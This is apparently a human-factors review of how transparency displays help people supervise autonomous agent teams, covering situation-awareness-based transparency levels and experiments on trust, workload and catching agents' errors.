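# Transparency of Autonomous Agent Teams to Human Supervisors: Which Displays Help Oversight and Which Do Not

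## What the supervisor of an agent team has to do, and what transparency means

An agent team is a set of autonomous robots or programs that divide a task among themselves, such as drones searching a hillside, ground robots patrolling a site, or language-model programs splitting up a piece of research. One person, the supervisor or operator, often monitors the whole team and can approve, correct or stop what it does. The supervisor seldom sees the agents at work and learns about them mostly from a screen. Transparency is the extent to which that screen shows what the agents are doing, why, and what they predict will happen.

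A search for a missing person illustrates the supervisor's job. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes search drones that change their behaviour in flight without waiting for permission. A drone that detects mist flies lower and slower to keep its camera images usable. A drone that detects a person with enough confidence stops searching and follows them. A drone with a low battery flies back to its launch point. Suppose all three happen within a minute in a team of four, and the software also assigns unsearched ground to whichever drone is free. Drone 1 slows down in mist, drone 2 follows something, drone 3 heads home, and drone 4 turns towards the sector that drone 3 has just left. The supervisor now sees four icons on the map moving in ways that nobody planned.

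To decide whether to intervene, the supervisor has to work out what each drone is doing and why, which drones are sharing which piece of work, and what will happen over the next few minutes. The decision can be hard. In one of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's scenarios, a drone mistakes a ball for a person and starts to track it. If drone 2 has done the same, it is using up its battery on a ball and no drone is searching its sector.

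### Supervisory control

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, defines it as work in which a person sets the initial conditions for a computer, monitors it, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. Closing the loop means repeatedly measuring the state of the world, comparing it with the goal and acting on the difference, without a person in between. For example, the autopilot keeps drone 1 at its altitude, while the supervisor only decides whether that altitude makes sense.

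In the short essay *Automation*, Sheridan divides supervision into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. In the search, the supervisor plans and programs by drawing the area on a map and entering it before take-off. Transparency matters most for monitoring, diagnosing and intervening, once the drones are in the air and their behaviour has begun to depart from the plan.

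How much the supervisor can do at that point depends on who has the authority to act. With a human in the loop, the person makes the plans and approves the actions, and the machine carries them out. With a human on the loop, as in the drone search, the machine makes and carries out its own decisions, and the person steps in when necessary by making a new plan, overriding a decision, withdrawing a permission or taking temporary control. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of US experts, also describes on-the-loop settings where operations run so fast that nobody expects a person to catch an error before it occurs. In those settings, the person can only switch the automation off or change how it behaves from then on.

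So the right to intervene is of little use without the means to do it. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes the requirement that a system give "enough information about the developing event so that the operator can intervene effectively", and another that a decision aid notify the operator when a problem exceeds its capability. Similarly, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that handing a decision up to a person achieves nothing if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. Good automation makes the problem worse, because the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information when it fails. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) discusses this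 effect as the automation conundrum.

### Situation awareness and the SAT levels

What the supervisor needs to know is usually called situation awareness. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, defined it in 1988 in three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements of the environment, level 2 is understanding what they mean, and level 3 is projecting their status into the near future. For example, a supervisor who sees that drone 3 has turned round has level 1. Knowing that its battery is low and that a sector has therefore lost its drone is level 2. Expecting drone 4 to reach that sector in three minutes and leave a gap somewhere else is level 3.

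In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) turned each of Endsley's requirements on the person into a requirement on the interface, restricted to information about the agent. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model has three levels. At level 1, the interface must show the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions so that the supervisor can perceive what it is doing. At level 2, it must show the agent's reasoning and the constraints the agent took into account so that the supervisor can comprehend its behavior. At level 3, it must show the agent's predicted outcomes, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in the prediction so that the supervisor can anticipate what will happen.

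Chen and colleagues give example displays for each level. At level 1, a dashed line on a map marks a vehicle's proposed route and becomes solid once the operator confirms the plan. A level 2 display can use larger icons for vehicles that can reach the target sooner and more opaque icons for those whose equipment better suits the task. A supervisor who wonders why the planner passed over the closest vehicle can then see from its faint icon that its equipment is less suitable. At level 3, a timeline gives each vehicle its own row and shows how long each part of the plan will take, while wide margins around a projected path show uncertainty about where the vehicle will go.

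Each level of situation awareness in Endsley's model builds on the ones below it, but a display can skip a level. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the interface can leave out the reasoning, because the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough for a decision.

Papers also number the levels differently. Chen and colleagues put an agent's goals and planned route at level 1. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025), which also builds on Endsley, puts goals at level 2 and planned actions at level 3, so a cleaning robot's projected path, which is similar to the dashed line on the map, counts as level 3. Two experiments described as tests of "level 2" may therefore have shown their participants different things, and it is safer to ask what was on the screen. The placement of uncertainty varies too. The SAT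 model attaches it to predictions, whereas the National Academies committee, drawing on Endsley's later work, finds it at every level: in the sensor data, the classification of those data, the forecast and the choice of action. For drone 2 and its ball, the uncertainty that matters is in the classification, and a display that showed only how certain the forecast was would omit it.

Transparency is a property of the interface and is distinct from the situation awareness of the person using it. Li and colleagues stress that transparency supplies information for situation awareness but does not guarantee it, because awareness also depends on timing, the sensory channel, where the person is looking and what else the task demands.

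### Transparency and explanation

People often use "transparency" and "explanation" interchangeably, but the National Academies committee separates them by time. Display transparency gives a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, while explainability provides the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation after the fact. In this terminology, transparency is what the interface keeps in view, and an explanation is a statement or picture that answers a question, typically why an agent did something or did not do something else.

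This distinction is independent of the SAT levels, since reasoning can be always visible, as with the faint icon, or hidden until somebody asks for it. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes showing air traffic controllers the agent's rationale for a decision only on request. By default, they would see the planned trajectories of all aircraft, the clearances ready for them to issue, and conflict alerts with suggested resolutions. The designers want controllers to be able to check during routine work that the plan keeps aircraft apart, without inspecting how the agent arrived at it. They had built prototypes but not yet tested them with controllers.

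One borderline case is an interface that shows explanations without the supervisor asking for them. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, who designed it, base this choice on the drones' high autonomy and the time pressure of the missions. Each explanation gives the event (such as mist), the drone's action (flying lower and slower) and the reason (to see better). These still count as explanations here because they answer a "why" question, even though nobody has asked it.

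Whether a real-time display or an explanation helps more depends on how much time there is. In the committee's opinion, people deciding under time pressure will rely mainly on the real-time display, and explanations will mostly improve their mental model (their working picture of how the system behaves) for the next occasion. When people have time to read and think, both can directly inform the decision.

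The word "transparent" is also ambiguous. Van de Merwe and colleagues distinguish "seeing through" a machine from "seeing into" it. An engineer may call a remote-controlled arm transparent when the operator sees through it, forgetting the arm is there and seeming to touch the distant object directly. Supervisors of autonomous agents need almost the opposite, a machine that is conspicuous and shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. The rest of this report uses "transparency" only in this second sense.

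### What a team adds

Researchers developed most of these ideas for one person working with one machine. Teams change the problem, and definitions of transparency differ accordingly. For Chen and colleagues, a transparent interface helps people understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020), which studies very large robot teams, includes all of these and adds roles and interactions.

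In their task, one person supervises four collectives of 200 simulated drones each. Every collective searches for the best site within 500 metres of its base, or hub, and then moves the hub there. Some sites lie within reach of more than one collective. If two collectives choose the same site, the first to arrive keeps it and the second has to go back to where it was, so the supervisor must prevent such conflicts. When two choices conflict, each may still be sound for the collective that makes it, so a display that justified each choice separately would not reveal the problem.

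Endsley's paper *Supporting Human-AI Teams* divides the awareness that people and AI systems need to share into awareness of the taskwork, the agents and the teamwork. In the drone search, these would be roughly how much ground the team has covered, what state drone 2 is in, and which drone now holds which sector. In older systems such assignments rarely changed, so an operator could learn them once. The National Academies committee points out that when roles shift during the mission, the supervisor has to track them as part of the current situation.

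The cause of one agent's action can also lie in other agents. Drone 4 turned because drone 3's battery ran low and a message reassigned its sector to drone 4. A panel that showed only drone 4's own reasoning could correctly report the new assignment without showing the supervisor why it was made. In a collective that works like a bee colony, the model for Roundtree and colleagues' task, scouts report sites to the hub and support builds up for one of them, so no single drone's reasoning explains the final choice.

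Teams of language-model agents raise the same difficulty in text. One developer interviewed for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) wanted an audit log because the interactions between agents show why something happened. A trace is a fuller form of such a log, recording an agent's messages, stated reasoning, tool calls and observations in time order. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) uses "process transparency" for an interface that shows an agent's plans, actions, tool use and intermediate states, which make up much of a trace.

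Supervision also gets harder as the team grows. A supervisor who checks each agent in turn for 15 seconds leaves every drone in a team of four unwatched for 45 seconds at a time. With twelve drones, the gap is 165 seconds. The number of pairs that could be interacting grows even faster, from 6 among four agents to 66 among twelve. Any item a designer adds to one agent's display is also repeated for every other agent. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang describe several problems that can result. The supervisor may receive more information than anyone can process (information overload), or fix on one item and miss something critical elsewhere (attentional tunnelling). Badly placed colours and alarms can make it hard to connect related facts. Any of these problems can give the supervisor a false picture of the mission even when all the correct information is on the screen.

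### What studies measure

Researchers judge a display by several outcomes. One is comprehension, which they usually treat as situation awareness. They can measure it by asking people what the agents are doing and will do next, by having people rate their own awareness, or by inferring it from behaviour such as where people look. Critics say the concept becomes circular when researchers infer from a bad decision that awareness was lost and then blame the decision on that loss. Direct questions avoid this problem because they test knowledge separately from the decision.

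Justification accuracy, a narrower measure, is how often a supervisor gives the true reason for an agent's action. Scoring it requires knowing that reason, which may differ from the one displayed. Fidelity is how closely a displayed reason matches the process that produced the action. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a fluent rationale can increase acceptance of a recommendation without identifying its real basis. A supervisor who repeats such a rationale is wrong about why the agent acted, even after reading the display correctly.

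For decisions, Chen and colleagues borrow the vocabulary of signal detection theory, a way of scoring yes-or-no judgements.

| The agent's proposal is | The supervisor | Signal detection term | Meaning for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | accepts it | Hit | Correct acceptance |
| Right | overrides it | Miss | A good proposal goes to waste |
| Wrong | overrides it and puts it right | Correct rejection | The supervisor catches the error |
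| Wrong | accepts it | False alarm | Overreliance |
| Wrong | overrides it with another mistake | None | The supervisor spots the error but does not repair it |

The two kinds of success need separate scores. If 80 of 100 proposals are right, a supervisor who accepts everything is correct 80 per cent of the time and never catches an error.

The remaining measures are response time, workload and trust. Workload is the mental effort that the task demands. Researchers mostly measure it with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, and sometimes with eye tracking or performance on a second task. They usually measure trust with questionnaires too, but a higher score is not always better. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a person who learns that a system is unreliable ought to trust it less. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system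 is.

These outcomes may not improve together. Anything that makes proposals more persuasive in general will lead supervisors to accept more of the wrong ones as well as more of the right ones. Workload could rise because there is more information to process, or fall because a supervisor who can see a fact directly no longer has to work it out. Van de Merwe and colleagues set out both arguments, and much may depend on the design of the display. A supervisor may respond quickly because they understand the situation or because they haven't checked it carefully. They can also understand a problem too late to act on it, or understand the one drone they were reading about while another flew off course.

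Even a supervisor who does well on justification accuracy can do badly on correct rejection, and the reverse is also possible. One supervisor may learn exactly why drone 2 began its pursuit, including the confidence score that triggered it, and still let the pursuit continue because the score was high. Another may see a ball in the video and call the drone back without knowing what the software was doing.

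## Displaying the reasoning behind a planning agent's recommendations

In the drone search, the software reassigned drones on its own and the supervisor could only step in afterwards. In many military experiments, a single planning agent instead recommends which vehicles should go where, and the supervisor accepts or rejects the plan. The supervisor doesn't have to follow every vehicle separately, but relies on the agent, which is sometimes wrong, for much of what they know about the team.

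*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three US research programmes, describes earlier trials in which a planning agent lightened its operators' workload and improved their performance. When the agent had a high level of autonomy, however, the operators became complacent and accepted its suggestions too readily. One remedy is to display the reasons for each recommendation so that operators can check them.

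### The base-defence experiments

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had college students defend a military base with unmanned air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, a simulated planning agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup, and the student decided which to carry out. Each student completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. In every block, the agent's first choice was wrong on three missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, so a student who always took the first choice would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time.

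The sparsest display showed only the basic plan (SAT level 1). A fuller one added the agent's reasoning (level 2), and the fullest also showed the agent's predicted outcomes and how uncertain they were (level 3). The information appeared in text, the appearance of the vehicle icons on the map, and a pie chart.

Students performed best with the fullest display. They were more likely to follow the agent when it was right and to reject its plan when it was wrong, and they trusted it more. Their response times did not increase, and neither did their workload, which Mercado and colleagues measured both by questionnaire and objectively. This was surprising because Helldin and colleagues had earlier found that people classifying targets with an automated aid were more accurate when given information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty, but took longer and reported more workload.

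The source of the agent's errors suggests that its reasoning was useful because it showed people where they knew something the agent did not. For example, the agent might recommend a ground vehicle because it is the fastest to arrive, when there is an intelligence report that the road is blocked. A student who sees only the route has to guess whether the agent took the report into account, but if the display gives speed and coverage as the reasons, the student can see that the report played no part. The 2018 review also describes the reverse case, in which the agent plans around a constraint that the person knows is unimportant.

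Because each display contained everything in the one before it, the experiment cannot show how much the predictions or the uncertainty would have helped without the reasoning. A follow-up by Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, added predictions and uncertainty in separate steps. All three of its displays included the reasoning. The second also included predictions, and the third included both predictions and uncertainty. According to the 2018 review, performance was again best with the fullest display and workload did not rise, but this time people took significantly longer to respond as the display became fuller.

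The uncertainty information probably does not fully explain the delay, since Mercado and colleagues' fullest display had included it without slowing anyone down. Stowers and colleagues also changed the layout, moving most of the transparency information from the map to a separate panel of text and sliding scales below it. Participants may have spent longer reading the panel. A few extra seconds may not matter to a supervisor choosing a plan without time pressure, but they could when several vehicles are waiting for a decision.

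### The RoboLeader experiments

RoboLeader, a program that coordinates a team of robots and reports to one person, had made its operators complacent. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments that tested whether people would check RoboLeader's suggestions more carefully if it gave its reasons.

Each participant guided a convoy of a drone, an unmanned ground vehicle and their own manned vehicle through a simulated city. When a hazard such as dense fog threatened the route, RoboLeader suggested a detour. If the participant did not acknowledge the suggestion within 15 seconds, the convoy kept to its original route. Meanwhile, the participant watched camera feeds for armed people and read text messages, which arrived about every 30 seconds. Some messages carried updates from command, and two updates in each half-hour scenario made one of RoboLeader's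 suggestions wrong.

RoboLeader made six suggestions per scenario, of which four were right. A participant who accepts everything therefore scores 67 per cent, the same as one who rejects both bad detours and two of the good ones:

| Participant | Good detours accepted | Bad detours rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Rejects both bad detours and two good ones | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 6 (67%) |
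| Checks every suggestion successfully | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 (100%) |

Wright and colleagues varied only RoboLeader's message. One group of participants saw only its recommendation to change route. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third group saw the recommendation, the reason, and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour. The researchers predicted an inverted U, a pattern familiar from studies of performance under stress. They expected some reasoning to improve decisions and reduce complacency, but more reasoning to undo part of the gain.

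Sixty people took part in the first experiment. Over three scenarios, each of them faced 12 good suggestions and 6 bad ones. The group averages were as follows, with the percentages worked out from them:

| Message | Bad detours accepted (of 6) | Bad detours rejected | Good detours rejected (of 12) | Total right (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 3.25 | 46% | 0.80 | 14.10 (78%) |
| Reason | 1.14 | 81% | 1.05 | 15.70 (87%) |
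| Reason and age of report | 2.65 | 56% | 0.80 | 14.70 (82%) |

(The published totals differ by up to 0.15 from what the two kinds of error imply.)

Adding the reason led people to accept about two thirds fewer bad detours. Adding the age of the report brought most of those errors back. Both differences were statistically significant, but the total score did not differ significantly across the three groups. Every group accepted nearly all the good detours, which made up two thirds of the suggestions, so even a large change in how often people caught errors moved the total by only a few points. Anyone who looked only at the total could have concluded that the reasons made little difference.

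Participants' trust and usability ratings would also have been a poor guide for a designer choosing between these messages. Those who saw only the reason caught the most errors, but they gave RoboLeader the lowest average trust rating of the three groups, significantly lower than the rating from those who also saw the age of the report. They also rated the system as less usable than either of the other groups did.

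The reason probably helped participants know what to check. They already had the facts they needed to route the convoy correctly without RoboLeader. When RoboLeader gave no reason, they had to remember which of many messages might bear on a recommended route change. If it cited fog, they could look for an update about fog, and an update from command that the fog had cleared would be a reason to reject the detour. Participants seem to have become more confident about overruling RoboLeader when it was wrong.

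The age of the report should have made this check easier. If command wrote ten minutes ago that the fog had cleared, an hour-old report is plainly out of date. But when there is no newer message, "one hour" could mean that the fog has probably gone or that it is well established. RoboLeader did not indicate how much the age mattered or whether it had taken the age into account. The researchers attribute people's deference to the agent to this ambiguity. They also suggest that the additional information began to overwhelm participants, but this is less plausible for an item only a few characters long.

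The results are therefore consistent with the inverted U but do not establish it. The inverted U is a prediction about the amount of reasoning displayed, but the experiment added only a single item, which was hard to interpret. A message with several clear reasons might have improved decisions further. According to the 2018 review, the effect could be different with less ambiguous information.

In the first experiment, the map marked events only on the convoy's current route. In the second, Wright and colleagues also marked events on the suggested detour, and this time RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on complacency, probably because participants could see the hazards on both routes and compare the routes themselves. A message about fog on the current route repeated part of what they could see and did not tell them whether the detour was worse.

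Differences between people mattered more in this experiment. Before the task, participants completed a questionnaire about how prone they were to complacency. High and low scorers were equally complacent when they saw no reasons. When they saw reasons, the less complacency-prone participants did better, mainly because the reasons seemed to harm the others' performance. The same short explanation may prompt some people to check a recommendation and reassure others that they don't need to.

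The early multi-robot studies provide stronger evidence for displaying the agent's reasoning than for displaying all available information. DST Group, the Australian defence research organisation, also noted this when it reviewed the studies.

### The same levels with a single agent

Results from experiments with one robot or program are less consistent. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested displays for a small ground vehicle that accompanies an infantry squad. They divided 45 students into three groups. The first saw the vehicle's current status, the second also saw which areas of terrain helped or hindered it, and the third saw all of this plus its predicted status and the uncertainty. The groups did not differ in workload or in how well they answered questions about the situation. Trust rose over the session only in the second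 group, which saw the reasoning about terrain without the predictions.

A later experiment on the same vehicle by Selkowitz and colleagues, described in the 2018 review, found clearer benefits. Each participant used four displays in turn, with icons that the designers had already tested on users. Participants were better at predicting the vehicle's actions when the display included its predictions. They also understood its reasons better when the display showed both reasoning and predictions than when it showed reasoning alone, which the SAT model's separate levels would not suggest. Workload did not change, and showing uncertainty as well brought no further benefit.

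Selkowitz and colleagues compared each person with themselves, which may be why they found an effect where Boyce and colleagues did not. The choice of display accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in comprehension scores, and a difference that modest is easy to miss when comparing three groups of about 15 people. Boyce and colleagues also introduced predictions and uncertainty together, so one could have obscured the effect of the other.

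*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) used a much faster task. The 180 participants, recruited online, played a game in which they shot down missiles heading for cities. An agent that made the wrong decision 20 per cent of the time could do the aiming. Participants were split into six groups of 30, and each group received a different visual aid, with two aids for each SAT level. Every group played both with and without the agent.

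When people played without the agent, an aid that numbered the missiles by priority and another that drew their paths each raised the share of hits that landed on real threats by about 5 percentage points, compared with playing with no help. An aid that drew the order in which the agent would move between targets lowered the share of threatening missiles that people destroyed by 9 points. Workload and how aware of the situation people felt did not differ significantly across the six aids.

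Daronnat and colleagues classed the harmful aid as level 3, but its harm is weak evidence against showing predictions. An agent's planned sequence of actions belongs to level 1 in Chen and colleagues' version of the model. The aid also showed people where to aim next in a game where they had only seconds to act, so the result is weak evidence about supervisors who are comparing two plans.

### Later experiments with several vehicles

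Since 2021, the psychologist Shayne Loft and his colleagues at the University of Western Australia have run a series of experiments on multi-vehicle planning. The results largely confirm that people make better decisions overall when they can see more of the agent's reasoning, but are weaker evidence that people catch more of its errors.

The task is narrower than running a whole base or convoy. On each mission, two unmanned vehicles could reach a search area, and an aid called the Recommender proposes one as Plan A and the other as Plan B. The better choice depends on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover the vehicle, each weighted by its importance to that mission. Events along the route, such as thunderstorms, change the figures. The participant has to check whether the Recommender's calculation is correct.

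*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared two displays of the Recommender's scoring. The medium-transparency display showed each vehicle's final score on each factor and which vehicle did better. The high-transparency display also showed the starting value, the events the Recommender had included, and how much it had added or subtracted for each.

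Suppose the map gives a drone's travel time as 30 minutes and a storm on its path adds 14, for a correct total of 44. The Recommender has wrongly added 10 and shows a score of 40. With the medium display, the participant has to add 30 and 14, compare the sum with 40, and then repeat this for the other factors and the other vehicle. With the high-transparency display, the participant only has to notice a 10 where the map shows 14. If the Recommender has left out the storm, the storm's symbol is missing from the bar.

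Participants in this experiment had to choose a plan and judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Choosing the right plan counted as a correct acceptance only if they also got this judgement right, so someone who agreed with good advice but missed a mistake in the figures behind it got no credit. The accuracy judgement also tests part of what a supervisor needs for justification accuracy, though participants did not have to give the reason in their own words.

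The researchers assigned 193 people to one of the two displays and to a Recommender that was reliable on either 65 or 90 per cent of 120 missions. People with the high-transparency display decided more accurately and quickly and reported less workload. When the Recommender was often wrong, people with the medium display tended to reject good advice as well, and the high-transparency display removed this tendency. When it was usually right, people were more inclined to accept its occasional bad advice, and the high-transparency display did not prevent this.

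The automation conundrum probably explains this too. Comparing the figures with the map had become easier, but people would have had little incentive to do it when only 12 of the 120 missions were inaccurate. This limits how far the result supports transparency in practice, because organisations would hope to use planners that are right at least that often. Participants also had an advantage that a supervisor in the field may never get, because they learned after every mission whether the advice and the information had been correct.

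Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested a larger difference between displays. The sparse display showed only how the Recommender had weighed the factors, and the full one added its calculations and the expected effect of events. A total of 131 students completed 100 missions with each display, and the advice was right 75 per cent of the time. With the full display they were more accurate, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more. In this task the full display does arithmetic that participants would otherwise have to do, which may explain why they decided faster even with more on the screen.

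Some participants also saw whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. This made no overall difference to their accuracy. When confidence was lower, they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, so they had become more sceptical without getting better at telling the two apart. Base-defence participants had benefited from a different kind of information about uncertainty, such as a statement that nobody knows how fog will affect a vehicle's speed. That statement identifies an assumption to think about, whereas a general confidence rating does not show where the mistake might be.

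Signal detection theory separates these two changes. Sensitivity is how well someone distinguishes good advice from bad, and bias is how inclined they are to agree with any advice at all. Let *H* be the share of correct plans that a person accepts and *F* the share of wrong plans that they accept. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Sensitivity is then *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and bias is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where a negative value means a leaning towards agreement. Here is an invented example with advice that is right 75 per cent of the time:

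| | Sparse display | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plans accepted (*H*) | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong plans accepted (*F*) | 40% | 38% |
| All decisions correct | 75% | 83% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.09 | 1.59 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.29 | −0.49 |

Overall accuracy and sensitivity both rise, almost entirely because people accept more of the good plans. A summary of this experiment could truthfully report that transparency helps people tell good advice from bad, even though they still accept nine or ten out of 25 wrong plans.

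Tatasciore and colleagues report that two earlier experiments by the same group produced this pattern. The fuller display increased sensitivity, but more by raising correct acceptance than by raising correct rejection, and it also made people more inclined to agree. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, greater transparency led people to reject fewer wrong plans, and their sensitivity fell. A detailed calculation can convince someone who never compares it with the map, and Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people do not always examine the additional information closely enough to verify the advice.

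The pattern was reversed in the first of Wright and colleagues' experiments, where nearly all the gain from seeing RoboLeader's reasons came from rejecting bad advice. One explanation is that the convoy participants already accepted about 93 per cent of the good detours without seeing any reasons, which left little room for improvement. Checking the advice also differs between the tasks. RoboLeader gave one short reason that a participant could compare with a message from command. The Recommender displays several figures for each vehicle, any of which could be wrong, and a participant who is short of time may check one or two and trust the rest.

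A further experiment separated the calculations from the advice. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave people different amounts of information about the vehicles, with or without a recommended plan. They expected the additional information to matter most to people who had no recommendation. Those people seemed to study it more closely, but it improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it. This suggests that reasoning is more useful for testing a specific proposal than for making a plan of one's own.

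The gains that Loft's group found are also moderate. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer experiment, planned using an effect on accuracy of 0.43 standard deviations from the group's previous studies, which is small to medium by the usual convention. Participants could switch between low and high transparency at will, but they used the advice no more accurately than they did with a fixed display.

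## Displaying what the agents are aiming at and where the mission is heading

A supervisor of many moving vehicles may not have time to check an agent's calculations. The display can instead mark on the map what each agent is aiming at, so that the supervisor can compare their own understanding of the task with the agents'.

A complete display marks each agent's destination, the objects that influenced its choice, and the result it expects. For drone 2 in the search, it could show a line to the drone's destination, a ring around the object it is following, and the time when its battery will force it to turn back. If the ringed object looks like a ball in the video, the supervisor knows that the drone has picked the wrong target, without knowing how its software recognises people. If the ring surrounds a real person but the line leads somewhere else, the drone has the right target but the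 wrong plan. In the SAT model, the destination belongs to level 1, the influencing objects to level 2 and the expected result to level 3.

This only works if the supervisor can compare the display with their own view of the scene. Without the video, the supervisor could see from the ring that drone 2 is following something but couldn't judge whether it should be.

### Relevant aircraft in air traffic control

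Air traffic controllers have a detailed picture of their sector, so they are well placed to judge a display of targets. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers watch two software agents direct simulated traffic. The agents come from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The agents issue clearances (instructions to change heading or level) and must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

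*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes Hawk as a decision tree whose rules come from training materials and interviews with experts. The other agent, Falcon, represents each aircraft's route as a series of waypoints and levels, and a search algorithm adjusts these until the routes are safe and efficient.

For a selected aircraft, the display put coloured circles around the "relevant" aircraft, those that limit its safe and efficient route. Hawk counts as relevant any aircraft that might come too close. Falcon first finds the aircraft that affect the most efficient route, then adds those that affect them, and plans for the whole set. The display drew Falcon's plans as magenta lines. Hawk does not plan beyond its next clearance, so controllers had to infer its intentions from a scrolling list of the clearances it had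 already given. Procter and colleagues chose these markings after talking with controllers, who already think about traffic in these terms.

The controllers commented aloud on the agents' behaviour. In one case, Hawk had treated an aircraft called TomJet as relevant because a faster aircraft might catch up with a slower one. The controllers pointed out that the speeds differed by only 12 knots, so closing a gap of 5 nautical miles would take 25 minutes. They could therefore identify the judgement that made Hawk too cautious.

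The controllers had less success explaining Hawk's handling of another aircraft, AKK8. Hawk kept giving it headings when, in their view, a competent controller would have let it resume its own navigation. They recognised this as over-controlling but could not explain it. The circles show which aircraft Hawk takes into account, but this did not help the controllers find out why it kept directing AKK8.

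Controllers liked seeing Falcon's complete plans but found them harder to interpret. This may be partly because of how Falcon chooses relevant aircraft. If the route of aircraft A depends on B, and the route of B depends on C, Falcon circles C as relevant to A, even if A and C never come near each other. A controller who expects a circle to mean a possible conflict could mistake this for an error.

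Even with the markings, the controllers often judged that the agents fell short of professional standards, and one described becoming steadily more negative as an agent repeated a mistake. This is consistent with calibrated trust rather than a general rise in trust. The controllers could also distrust an agent whose actions were safe. Carvell and colleagues explain that trainee controllers learn to keep aircraft safely apart even if nobody issues another instruction. An agent that relies on later corrections could keep the required distances and still look unprofessional.

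These findings are preliminary. The sessions were formative, meant to improve a design still in development, and Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part or how many of the agents' errors the controllers found. The study did not compare the display with one that lacked circles, so the controllers might have noticed Hawk's caution from its clearances alone. They also had no other work to do, and thinking aloud encourages people to look for faults. Because they only watched, the study cannot show whether the markings would help a controller reject a bad clearance in time.

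A stricter test could use Carvell and colleagues' procedure, in which at least seven instructors from the NATS training college independently scored each of 19 half-hour runs, some controlled by trainees and some by agents. Researchers could replay the same runs with and without the circles, add known errors, and count how many the instructors find. They would still need expert judges because, as Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) point out in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, which concerns the same simulator, automatic measures of safety and efficiency do not capture overall competence.

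### Sharing a robot team with another operator

When two people direct the same robots, each also has to know what the other is trying to do. In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) studied this with 18 students working in pairs with nine real robots. Each pair had eight minutes to move six objects into a goal area, for a maximum of eight points. The students gave commands on tablets that added virtual markers to the camera picture. If both students commanded the same robot, it followed the later command, so they could easily undo each other's work.

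Every pair played four games, one with each version of the interface, in random order:

- With no transparency, operators could give commands but got no information back from the interface.
- With central transparency, each robot carried an arrow for its heading and a label for its current task.
- With peripheral transparency, panels at the edge of the screen showed which robots and objects were in use, and a log listed the other operator's last three commands. An operator could also reserve an object, which put a red lock on its icon on the other tablet.
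- Mixed transparency combined the central and peripheral versions.

Patel and colleagues describe the central version as showing information about an operator's own task and the peripheral version as showing information about the other operator's. The versions they built were less distinct, because the central one also showed the other operator's commands when the camera pointed at the relevant robot or object, and the peripheral one also showed the state of the robots. The experiment therefore compared where information appeared as much as whose task it was about.

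| Participants' rating | From highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the teammate's intentions | Mixed, peripheral, central, none |
| Understanding of what the robots were doing | Central, peripheral, mixed, none |
| Quality of the information | Mixed, central, peripheral, none |
| Overall trust | Peripheral, mixed, central and none (tied) |
| Effort | None, peripheral, central, mixed |
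| Frustration | None, central, mixed, peripheral |

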